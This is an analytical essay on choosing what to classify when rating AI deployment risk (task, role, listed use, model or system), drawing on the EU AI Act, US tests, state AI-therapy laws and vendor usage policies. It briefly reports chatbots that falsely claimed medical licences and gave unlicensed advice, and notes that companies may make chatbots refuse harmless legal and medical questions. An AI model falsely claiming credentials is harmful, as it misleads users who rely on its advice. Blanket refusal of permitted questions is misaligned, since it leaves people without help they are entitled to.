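# What to Classify When Rating the Risk of an AI Deployment: Task, Role, Sector, Model or System

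## What is being classified, and why the choice matters

Risk classification of AI means giving an AI deployment a label such as "high-risk" or "minimal-risk" and using that label to decide which safeguards apply, such as testing before release, record-keeping and human review. A deployment, here, is a particular AI system that a particular organisation uses for particular purposes. Such labelling is central to the risk-based approach, which *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes as the dominant way of governing AI worldwide. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) examined European food-safety rules and Australian financial supervision and found no agreed definition of the approach, only a range of arrangements in which risk analysis and categories inform what the regulator does.

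Regulators have not all chosen to classify the same thing. Canada scores each federal project that automates a decision about people, using 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, and places it on one of four levels. China requires a security evaluation of generative AI services that can sway public opinion. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes both schemes. Levy and Perl explain that aviation engineers classify at a finer level, rating every function of an aircraft by how critical it is, and that a function like flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

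The choice of unit matters because it determines which facts can affect the risk rating. For example, rating occupations leaves out whether the software can file a customs form on its own, while rating models leaves out whether the output goes to a film fan or a surgeon.

### Five candidates

Five units come up again and again in laws and proposals:

- A task is one describable piece of work with an input and an output. "Classify goods according to tariff coding system" is a task on O\*NET OnLine's *Customs Brokers* page (O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations).
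- A role is the occupation or licensed function whose work the AI does or assists, such as customs broker.
- A listed use is a purpose that a law names as high-risk, usually grouped by sector. Helping judges to interpret the law is one on the European Union's list.
- A model is the trained AI itself, before anyone builds it into a product. GPT-3.5 is a model.
- A system is the model together with its data, tools, permissions, human reviewers and surrounding process. ChatGPT, the online service that ran on GPT-3.5 in early 2023, is a system.

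These words mean different things in different fields. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) uses "task" for a technique, such as document summarisation, and "use" for the specific problem, such as summarising a meeting transcript. Its "use" is roughly what a labour economist would call a task.

The line between model and system is also less clear than the list suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It proposes defining a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. This definition of a system is narrower than the one above, which also includes the people who check the output. Where the boundary falls can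 determine who is held responsible for a harm. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which the paper recounts, a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene output. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added had elicited the output. The paper also notes that the EU AI Act attaches duties to "general-purpose AI models" without defining "AI model".

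A sixth candidate is the company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to apply frontier AI rules based on the developer's characteristics, with less emphasis on models and uses. The proposal concerns a handful of large laboratories, so it gives little help to anyone rating a deployment at an ordinary firm.

### One assistant, five labels

Suppose a US company that imports medical devices buys a single AI assistant for its office. The assistant assigns tariff codes, which determine the duty on each product. It checks suppliers against sanctions lists, which are government lists of people and firms that others may not trade with. It also drafts the text that patients read before agreeing to join a trial of a new device, and it summarises meetings.

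This mixture arises naturally under US rules. According to the FDA's *Import and Export of Investigational Devices*, guidance from the US regulator of medical products, anyone who imports a device for clinical investigation must either act as the sponsor of that investigation or make sure that someone else does. One small firm can therefore end up dealing with both customs officers and trial patients.

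Here is how the five units might label this one deployment. The labels are illustrative.

| Unit | What receives the label | Label the deployment might get |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use | Each purpose, checked against a law's list | Not high-risk, if none of the four purposes is on the list |
| Role | The customs broker, the compliance officer, the trial staff | High, if licensed or clinical work raises the label |
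| Task | Coding, screening, drafting and summarising, each on its own | Mixed: perhaps high for consent text and low for the rest |
| Model | The general-purpose model underneath | The same as for every other product built on that model |
| System | The assistant with its permissions and reviewers | High if it can act unreviewed, lower if a qualified person signs off |

Nothing about the company changes from row to row.

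A single law can also use two of these units side by side. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system's classification depends mostly on its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies this rule to agents, meaning AI that carries out work in several steps with software tools, and finds that an agent's field of application determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of its architecture. For models, the Act uses measures of ability and of the computing power used in training. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, while the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For the importer, this means that the developer of the underlying model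 may already owe duties under EU law whatever the assistant is used for, while a separate inquiry into the assistant's purpose would decide whether it counts as high-risk.

### Likelihood, severity and exposure

People often fail to separate how likely an error is, how bad it would be, and whether AI can do the work at all. This causes much of the confusion about "risky tasks."

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is standard in engineering, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces it to ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several defensible readings.

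For probability, everything hangs on the event. Suppose the importer's assistant gets one tariff code in 1,000 wrong and assigns 5,000 codes a year. The chance that any given code is wrong is 0.1%. The chance of at least one wrong code during the year, if errors are independent, is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Both numbers are correct, and a vendor and a regulator will probably not quote the same one. (Real errors may well not be independent. An assistant that miscodes a catheter once is likely to miscode it in every shipment.)

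For the combination, the obvious reading is expected risk: multiply the probability of each harmful event by its severity and add up the results,

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E).$$

Rating risk by average cost per document can make very different failures look alike. Suppose an AI assistant botches one meeting summary in 20, wasting €20 worth of time on each botched summary. Suppose it also omits a serious side effect from one consent form in 100,000, and someone prices that harm at €100,000. Both failures cost an average of €1 per document, but few people would want the same safeguards for both. The €100,000 price is also dubious, because a patient who agreed to a trial without learning of the danger has lost something that is hard to measure in money.

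Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking severities where no common unit exists. In their "severity-first" method, assessors set a threshold for severity and estimate probability only for the cases that exceed it. They argue that the AI Act already works this way implicitly, which seems a fair reading of its structure. The method is also practical, because the probability of a rare harm is the hardest number to get. From here on, "stakes" will mean something close to severity in this sense: the size of the harm if the output is wrong, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it.

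Exposure is a separate concept, which labour economists use for whether AI could speed up a piece of work. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate the 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET, which cover 923 occupations. The models judged whether access to a current AI system could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose assistant can do that alone, 0 if nothing can, and ½ if it would take extra software, deeper integration or the ability to read images. The ½ is a convention that cannot be tested against data, and Mouchel and colleagues found that it largely determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark they compare it with.

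That exposure score does not measure harm. The 2023 benchmark gave general paediatricians an exposure of 48%, which is a claim about doctors' time, not about what happens to a child after a wrong dose. Exposure scores are still tempting to anyone who needs a risk label, because they already exist for nearly every occupation, task by task.

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) score capability and risk separately. They broke the same 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four AI models score each activity from 0 to 3 for whether AI could do it, and from 1 to 5 for the consequences of failure, where 4 means serious litigation and 5 means injury or death. A consequence score of 4 caps the activity's automation index at 0.3, and a 5 sets it to zero, however capable the AI is.

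### Errors in both directions

Under-classification gives a deployment a lower risk label than its stakes warrant, and over-classification gives it a higher one. The importer's assistant is under-classified if it is labelled "minimal-risk" because most of its work is clerical and, as a result, nobody reviews the consent text. It is over-classified if the company has to run a full conformity assessment before the assistant may summarise the Monday meeting.

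Someone stands to gain from either error. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation of risk gives the lower classification. The AI Act leaves room for this because a provider or deployer whose system falls under a listed use can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk and take it out of the high-risk class. A company could even benefit from collecting little data on harm. If it then observes no harm and treats harm it has never observed as having zero probability, its estimated risk is also zero.

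The European legislator has lately worried about the opposite error. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains in its recitals that the old definition of a "safety component" was unclear enough to risk stretching the high-risk label beyond what the risk justified. The new wording turns on whether the system's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the recital leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose. So the cure for over-classification hands more of the decision to the party with a motive to under-classify. (The amended definition does still cover components whose failure would endanger people or property, which limits the damage.)

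Calling a label too low requires some view of the right level, but Levy and Perl observe that none of the major AI frameworks states in numbers what risk is acceptable. Aviation has such a number, one in a billion. Without one for AI, people who disagree about whether a deployment is under-classified may simply be disagreeing about how much risk to accept.

### Where the positions part

Most of the argument over units comes down to four questions of fact and judgement.

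A description of the task may not be enough to judge the stakes. Piorkowski and colleagues note that summarising a film review for oneself may be low-risk, while summarising a legal contract may be high-risk, though the technique is identical. A more specific task label, such as "summarise a legal contract", can capture this difference, but every added detail (whose contract, who relies on the summary, whether a lawyer reads the original) moves the label closer to a rating of the whole system.

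Whether AI can do an activity seems to be easier to judge from a short description than how serious a failure would be. Gao and Huang stripped their activities of occupational context and asked 31 experts to re-score 100 of them. On whether AI could do the work, the experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with the AI models' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the consequences of failure, the correlation was only 0.53 for experts in risk and management and 0.57 for technologists. On the 34 activities where the AI models had disagreed most among themselves, the models' average score was 2.51, against 2.86 from the risk and management experts. Gao and Huang attribute this gap to the experts' sense of legal liability, but it could also arise because people given a bare phrase imagine different settings for it.

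Views differ on whether a later human check lowers the stakes. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats risk as arising from the use of a system for a specific decision. It considers how much the AI's output influences that decision relative to other evidence, and whether someone would detect an error before it did harm. On that view, a customs broker who reviews every code changes the rating. The contrary view is that a check makes harm less likely but no less severe, and that the label should not assume the check works. A rating of the system takes the reviewer into account, unlike a rating of the task alone, so how far the two should differ depends heavily on how good reviewers are in practice.

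The choice of unit can affect whether different people applying the scheme get the same answer. *Self-Service or Not* (2026), a study of how to guide practitioners through the AI Act's categories, starts from the observation that applying them is difficult and takes specialised expertise. If that is right, a crude unit that everyone applies the same way could protect people better than a subtle one that each company interprets differently.

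The choice also depends on which kind of error is worse. Under-classification tends to harm outsiders, such as the trial patient who signed a defective consent form. Over-classification burdens the company first, and then whoever would have benefited from a tool the company decided not to use. Someone who fears the unreviewed consent form will accept a broad label that also covers the meeting summaries, but someone who thinks such accidents are rare, while every use would require paperwork, will not.

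## Classifying by sector and listed use

The EU AI Act is the most elaborate scheme built on listed uses, and it labels a system largely by what the system is meant for. There are good reasons to build a law this way, but it produces some odd results, most of which come from relying on intended use.

### The case for a list

When the law lists uses, the legislature judges how bad a failure would be, instead of companies, which have a motive to rate their own risk low. It makes that judgement once, in public, for everyone. A member of parliament who knows nothing about machine learning can still have a view on whether software should help decide asylum claims. Voters can hold the member to that view, whereas an election debate about the weights in a scoring formula is unlikely.

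Companies benefit too, because they can read the list before they build anything. A start-up that plans to sell CV-sorting software knows from the first day which rules will apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that, under the Act, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must assess the system's intended use before it goes on sale, and that the resulting class holds in every member state. Companies could not know a system's class this early under a rule based on its actual effects, because nobody would have seen those effects yet.

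Lists can also cover harms that are hard to capture in a formula. In most of the Act's listed uses, an institution decides something about a person, such as whether they get a school place, a job, a benefit or a visa. The person usually has legal rights in that situation, such as equal treatment or an appeal, and often can't turn to another institution. The harm from a wrongly refused asylum claim is as hard to express in euros as the harm from a defective consent form, but legislators can put asylum on the list without estimating that figure.

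### Article 6, step by step

Article 6 of the Act contains its classification rules, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on them on 19 May 2026. The chapter on listed uses alone runs to nearly 150 pages, which somewhat weakens the claim that a company can classify its system just by reading the list. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Artificial intelligence* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by 24 November, when Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported a new consultation on a different document, a template for impact assessments. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the July 2026 amendment to the Act and quotes a definition that legislators have since changed.

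**Is it an AI system?** The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission says that some automated decision-making systems fall outside this definition. A program that refuses benefits by applying fixed rules written by officials could be one of them, even though its refusal affects the applicant just as much as one from an AI system. This first test therefore depends on how the software works, and the stakes are considered only afterwards.

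Classification starts with the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The evidence for it is the provider's own instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements. Foreseeable misuse is a separate legal concept, defined as falling outside the intended purpose. Providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. Once the purpose is settled, a system can become high-risk by either of two routes.

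**The product-safety route.** Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, covering among other things toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions, which the European Commission treats as cumulative:

- The system is itself a product under one of those laws, or it is a safety component of such a product.
- That product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the rules.

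The AI Act's test for danger therefore comes from older product law. If that law does not require an outside check of the product, an AI component in it is not high-risk by this route, even if the component's failure could injure someone.

A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The Commission's example is AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI's purpose is efficiency, not safety, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. AI that schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a large bill. This failure test comes closer than any other part of Article 6 to rating stakes directly, and it leaves the provider less room to choose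 how its system is classified.

The July amendment kept this structure but clarified its limits. The European Union added a paragraph to Article 6 that excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, performance and the like, and a second that brings a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas example should be classified as before. The second paragraph does not mention property, although the general definition does, so it is less clear how to classify an optimiser that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone. A product that needs an outside check only for reasons such as radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

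That second condition is still the more contentious. Osborne Clarke read the Commission's draft as interpreting it broadly, which would make substantially more systems high-risk. The amendment softens the consequences of that classification. Some product laws let a manufacturer follow official technical standards instead of getting an outside assessment. The manufacturer keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements, so a high-risk product can reach the market on the manufacturer's own assessment.

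Legislators moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. Article 6 still determines whether AI in a factory machine is high-risk, but most of the resulting duties will come from the machinery rules, which the Commission must amend to match.

**The listed uses.** Annex III names eight areas and, within them, 25 numbered entries.

| Area | Entries | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Identifying people remotely; recognising emotions |
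| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
| Education and training | 4 | Deciding on admission; evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment | 2 | Recruiting people; managing them at work |
| Essential services | 4 | Assessing eligibility for public benefits; scoring a person's credit |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
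| Migration, asylum and borders | 4 | Assessing the risk posed by someone seeking entry |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Assisting judges; influencing the outcome of an election |

The European Commission stresses that only the uses listed within these areas count and that the list is exhaustive. It includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. A bank, a school or a police force can therefore run plenty of AI that is not high-risk under the Act.

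Once a system's purpose matches a listed use, adding a human reviewer does not change its class. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter what the system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for work such as narrow procedural tasks.

If the Act applied to the medical-device importer's assistant, the assistant would not qualify as high-risk through the product route, because it writes documents about devices but is not part of one. None of its four jobs seems to match any of the 25 entries either. The assistant would therefore not be high-risk, whether it was writing text for trial patients or summarizing meetings.

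### When the rules start

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The European Union gave delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard on high-risk AI, which covers quality management, came out only in October 2026.

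Systems already on the market get further relief, because the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold in time, every later unit of the same type and model gets the same relief. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For some years, two hiring tools that do identical work could be subject to different requirements because one went on sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. This relief may matter less for AI products than for lifts, since software vendors redesign their products often, but much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

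Uuk reports that, also from 2 December 2027, certain organisations that deploy listed systems must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using them.

### The American alternative: start from the decision

American drafters have tended to focus on the decision the AI informs. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Under it, a use is "high-impact" when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, though they can conclude otherwise in a particular case.

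Colorado's 2024 AI statute applied a similar idea to private companies. As enacted, it covered systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision materially affects whether, or on what terms, someone gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, schooling, health care, legal services or an essential government service. The legislature postponed the statute in 2025, before it took effect, so the 2024 wording is more useful as an example of how such a law can work than as a guide to Colorado companies' current obligations.

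These tests cover much of what Annex III covers, but they differ in how much the AI's output has to matter to the decision. For example, a tool might rank job applicants for a recruiter who still reads every application in full. In the EU, the tool matches an entry on the list because it is used for recruitment, regardless of how carefully the recruiter reads. Under the federal wording, the classification depends on whether the ranking is a principal basis for the choice, and with this recruiter it may not be. Colorado's "substantial factor" test seems easier to meet, since a ranking can decide a close case without being the main reason for the choice.

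The American approach has the advantage of following what happens to people, and its wording can cover a new kind of consequential decision without anyone amending a list. But the classification then depends on the recruiter's habits. If the recruiter reads every application in March but opens only the top ten by September, the ranking has become the principal basis for rejecting everyone else. The tool's class has therefore changed, though no one bought, modified or reconfigured anything. A provider cannot know this before sale, and the deployer may not notice it and has little reason to check.

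Neither approach fits the importer's consent text well. Both are designed for decisions that an institution makes about a person, whereas a trial patient makes the decision personally, relying on what the AI wrote. A cautious federal agency might accept the argument that the text is a principal basis for a decision affecting the patient's health. That argument would be harder to make under Colorado's 2024 wording, which focused on whether a consumer receives or is denied a service.

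### Harmful uses that are not on the list

The obvious objection to a closed list is that systems outside it can also cause harm. EU legislators more or less conceded this when they widened the permission to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. They justified the change partly by the harm that biased systems outside the high-risk class can do. Their example was software that scores applications for public permits and licences, where bias can restrict people's rights or shut some groups out of public services. A taxi driver wrongly refused a licence has lost a livelihood just as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool has, but only the hiring tool is clearly on the list.

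The line around credit scoring is just as awkward. According to the European Commission, sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that scores a sole trader using only business data falls outside the entry on personal credit. So does an assessment of an owner who personally backs a loan to an incorporated company, because the main beneficiary is the company. The owner may still have a great deal to lose. The classification depends on the borrower's legal form, presumably because a provider can establish this in advance.

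Defenders of the list reply that it can grow. The European Commission must review the listed uses every year and can add one by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. An addition takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. This is quick by the standards of EU legislation. The Commission can also remove uses in the same way, which lets it correct over-classification.

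However, this power can fill gaps between listed uses but does little for a whole field the legislature overlooked, which weakens the reply considerably. Article 7 of the Act allows the Commission to add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only where the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Licence scoring could plausibly join the entries on essential public services. Drafting consent text for a medical trial fits none of the eight areas well, so adding it would probably take a new act of Parliament and Council rather than a delegated act.

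The other weakness is timing. The July amendment also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Legislators added this ban within two years of the Act's entry into force, which is reasonably fast, but they acted because nudification apps had already spread and were hurting people. Any list that people amend in response to evidence will have this lag, which matters most for irreversible harms.

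A better defence is that uses left off the list are still subject to other laws. Data protection law, discrimination law and the rules on medical research apply whatever label the AI Act gives. On this view, Annex III only has to list the uses for which existing law needs AI-specific additions. That is a reasonable position, but it means that "not high-risk" only describes the coverage of one law, and a company would be wrong to read it as a finding that its system is safe.

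### Systems sold for everything

A list of purposes works well for classifying products that have one purpose. A general-purpose assistant can write poems, rank job applicants and mark exams, and its provider may never have specified which of these it is for. If leaving the purpose unspecified kept a system off the list, the most versatile products would be the easiest to keep off it.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would be taken to include those uses, making it high-risk. The Commission would apply this in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote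 it. Any limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

This closes the crudest loophole and should discourage vendors from advertising a product for hiring while disclaiming hiring in the small print. It also makes the label depend heavily on how the vendor describes the product. Suppose two vendors offer the importer the same software, so that patients would read the same consent text whichever vendor it chose. One vendor sells the software as an assistant "for all your office work", with no exclusions. Office work can include sorting job applications, so paragraph 12 would probably make that version high-risk, even though the importer never uses it for hiring. The other vendor sells it as a trade-documents assistant and rules out every listed use in all its materials, so that version is not high-risk.

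The second approach costs a vendor less, but excluding a risky use does not necessarily prevent it. If the importer later starts using the restricted assistant to screen applicants, it has changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the importer can then become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Normally the original provider must help the new one by handing over documentation and explaining known failures. But under the text as amended by the European Union, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. So the exclusion that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk class can also leave a small importer responsible for a system that it did not build and cannot inspect.

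That arrangement is defensible, because the importer chose to ignore the instructions and a vendor can hardly prepare documentation for every use it has forbidden. But it may not protect job applicants, since it relies on the importer realising that it has become a provider.

Paragraph 12 is also open to legal doubt. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the Commission itself separates that from foreseeable misuse, so treating unspecified but foreseeable uses as intended stretches the definition. This seems justified when a vendor invites customers to use a product for anything, since "anything" includes hiring. It is harder to justify when a vendor has merely been vague, and a court could disagree with the Commission about which of the two a vendor has done.

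The ban on nudification apps handles the same difficulty differently. It covers providers whose systems are intended to make nudified images, and also any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them without significant technical changes, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Providers of general image generators cannot avoid that second test by marketing them for other uses. Assessors have to examine what the system can do and what safeguards it has, which takes much more work than checking its advertised use against a list.

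## Classifying by occupation or professional role

Legislatures already require licences for work they consider too dangerous for unqualified people, such as the work of doctors, lawyers and therapists. A risk scheme could borrow those judgements by classifying any AI as high-risk if it does, or helps with, work for which a person would need a licence.

### The case for borrowing licences

Professional licences are issued to people, but licensing laws usually describe an activity. A typical statute defines the practice of a profession, forbids anyone without a licence to engage in it, and sets up a board to grant and revoke licences. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, for example, defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Software can fit that definition as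 easily as an unlicensed person can, so legislators don't need a new category for it. Many licensing laws also protect titles, which makes it an offence to pose as a doctor even without treating anyone.

Licensed occupations are an attractive basis for classification because a licence comes with safeguards. Entrants have to train and pass exams. Courts judge a professional's conduct against what a competent colleague would have done. When something goes wrong, a named and often insured person can be sued and can lose the right to practise. The EU has had to write new technical standards for its high-risk class of AI systems, and they are late, whereas medical boards already have standards and have enforced them for decades.

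Another argument is consistency with how the law treats people. Gonzalez (2026) points out in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill with bad advice is criminally liable. She wants the same standard for chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed.

But a licence is imperfect evidence of danger, because licensing also protects the incomes of licence holders. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), the Illinois law is meant to protect both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. American states also license barbers, but few people would want to require a conformity assessment for software that recommends haircuts.

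It is also unclear what it would mean for AI to hold a licence. An exam is a reasonable test of a person because someone who can answer the questions can usually do the related work. This is much less true of AI, whose abilities are less even. Boards can also discipline people by threatening their livelihood, which a chatbot does not have. The state therapy laws therefore use licensing mainly to decide which human must be involved.

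### State laws on AI therapy

An Illinois law from August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR, 2025) can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation.

By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also listed Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) notes that these bans rest largely on the states' authority to license mental health professionals.

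But "ban" covers two kinds of law. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont restrict the practice of therapy, while Tennessee restricts use of the professional title. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence that bars anyone from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho has passed a similar law. Nevada restricts both, so a company there may not imply that its AI is a therapist or a doctor, or offer an AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care.

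A law that restricts the use of professional titles prevents deception but doesn't regulate the work. In Tennessee, a chatbot that never claims credentials can apparently still counsel people. Claiming credentials probably affects how much users trust the advice, but terrible advice to a suicidal teenager is just as dangerous when the chatbot claims none.

Even the practice laws depend partly on how a company presents its product. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only exchanges "in a clinical or professional setting". A general-purpose assistant that people confide in, but that nobody markets as therapy, seems to fall outside the ban. The EU's reliance on intended purpose has the same weakness, but it matters more here because general assistants have far more users than therapy apps. Newsday reported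 complaints from app developers, policymakers and mental health advocates that the patchwork of state laws is not enough to protect users.

A rule built on roles can also treat identical work differently. The Illinois definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on what a therapist may delegate to AI do not seem to bind psychiatrists, who are physicians. A client might hear the same words from the same software in either office. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem by counting physicians as mental health professionals, along with peer support providers and unlicensed psychotherapists.

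A more basic difficulty is that licensing law compares the chatbot with a qualified therapist. Someone who types to a chatbot at two in the morning may have no therapist, and the alternative is then no help at all. Utah has allowed for this. Moen explains that the state permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and bars companies from selling what users type. Whether Utah or Illinois protects people better depends on how good the chatbots are, which a rule based on roles does not measure.

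### Chatbots that claim to have a licence

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news outlet Spotlight PA. A reporter chose or created a doctor character where possible, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. On five sites the character gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The test is good evidence that the sites do not prevent such claims, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users come across them, because the reporter went looking for doctors.

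Gonzalez's bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), would regulate more than the use of professional titles. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot for actual damages if its answer would have been unauthorised practice had a human given it. A company that only licenses out the underlying technology would not be liable. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be no defence. The law firm Dechert notes that the bill covers many professions, while the laws in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee are narrower. The bill reached a third reading in the Senate in March 2026 but was in the Rules Committee by July.

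Classifying by occupation applies the licensing approach directly and is easy to understand. But it relies on a line between general information and professional practice that was never sharp, even for people. A friend can tell a tenant what the law says about deposits, but telling the tenant what to do about a particular lease starts to look like legal practice. A conversation with a chatbot can move from one to the other in a few messages. A company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse all legal and medical questions, including the many that are harmless.

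Courts may have to decide how far existing law applies to chatbots. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment.

### What AI companies require of their customers

AI developers have written the licensing approach into their terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds credentials. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the earlier terms, which applied to any "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". The new wording looks narrower, because someone who asks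 ChatGPT about their own rash is not building a tool for others. OpenAI does not list which advice requires a licence, so this presumably depends on local law and could differ between states.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, starts from a list of eleven areas of use, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. If the AI recommends something about an individual in one of these areas, a "qualified person" with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone delivers it or acts on it. This person needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying activity. An older version of the rule covered legal, medical and financial advice to consumers and called for review by "a qualified professional in that field". The current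 rule can also apply to a hiring manager or a benefits officer, who usually needs no licence.

In this arrangement, the listed use determines whether the work is high-risk, and the role determines who may check it. Roles are probably more useful for choosing who checks the work than for rating its risk. A cardiology licence is decent evidence that someone can spot a bad cardiac recommendation, but it is little help in judging how much harm a particular recommendation could do.

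Anthropic requires no review for general information, internal drafts that are not the final recommendation, or the application of a fixed rule without judgement about the individual. Where the law allows, an insurer may let the AI pay a claim in full without review, but rejecting a claim requires review. At the medical-device importer, tariff coding would also be excluded, as a business operation that involves no decision about a specific individual. The consent text could count either as general information, since every patient gets the same text, or as a legal document that the company prepares for patients to sign.

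These are contract terms, and a developer can suspend a customer who breaks them, but the developer can rarely tell whether a doctor read the output. Bloomberg Government describes such terms as a way for developers to shift liability to their users. That may be a large part of their purpose, but a conscientious customer can still use them as guidance.

### One occupation, many tasks

A therapist books appointments, bills insurers and assesses whether clients are at risk of suicide. A single risk rating for the occupation will be wrong for some of these tasks. A high rating would require unnecessary safeguards for booking appointments, while a lower one would require too few for assessing suicide risk.

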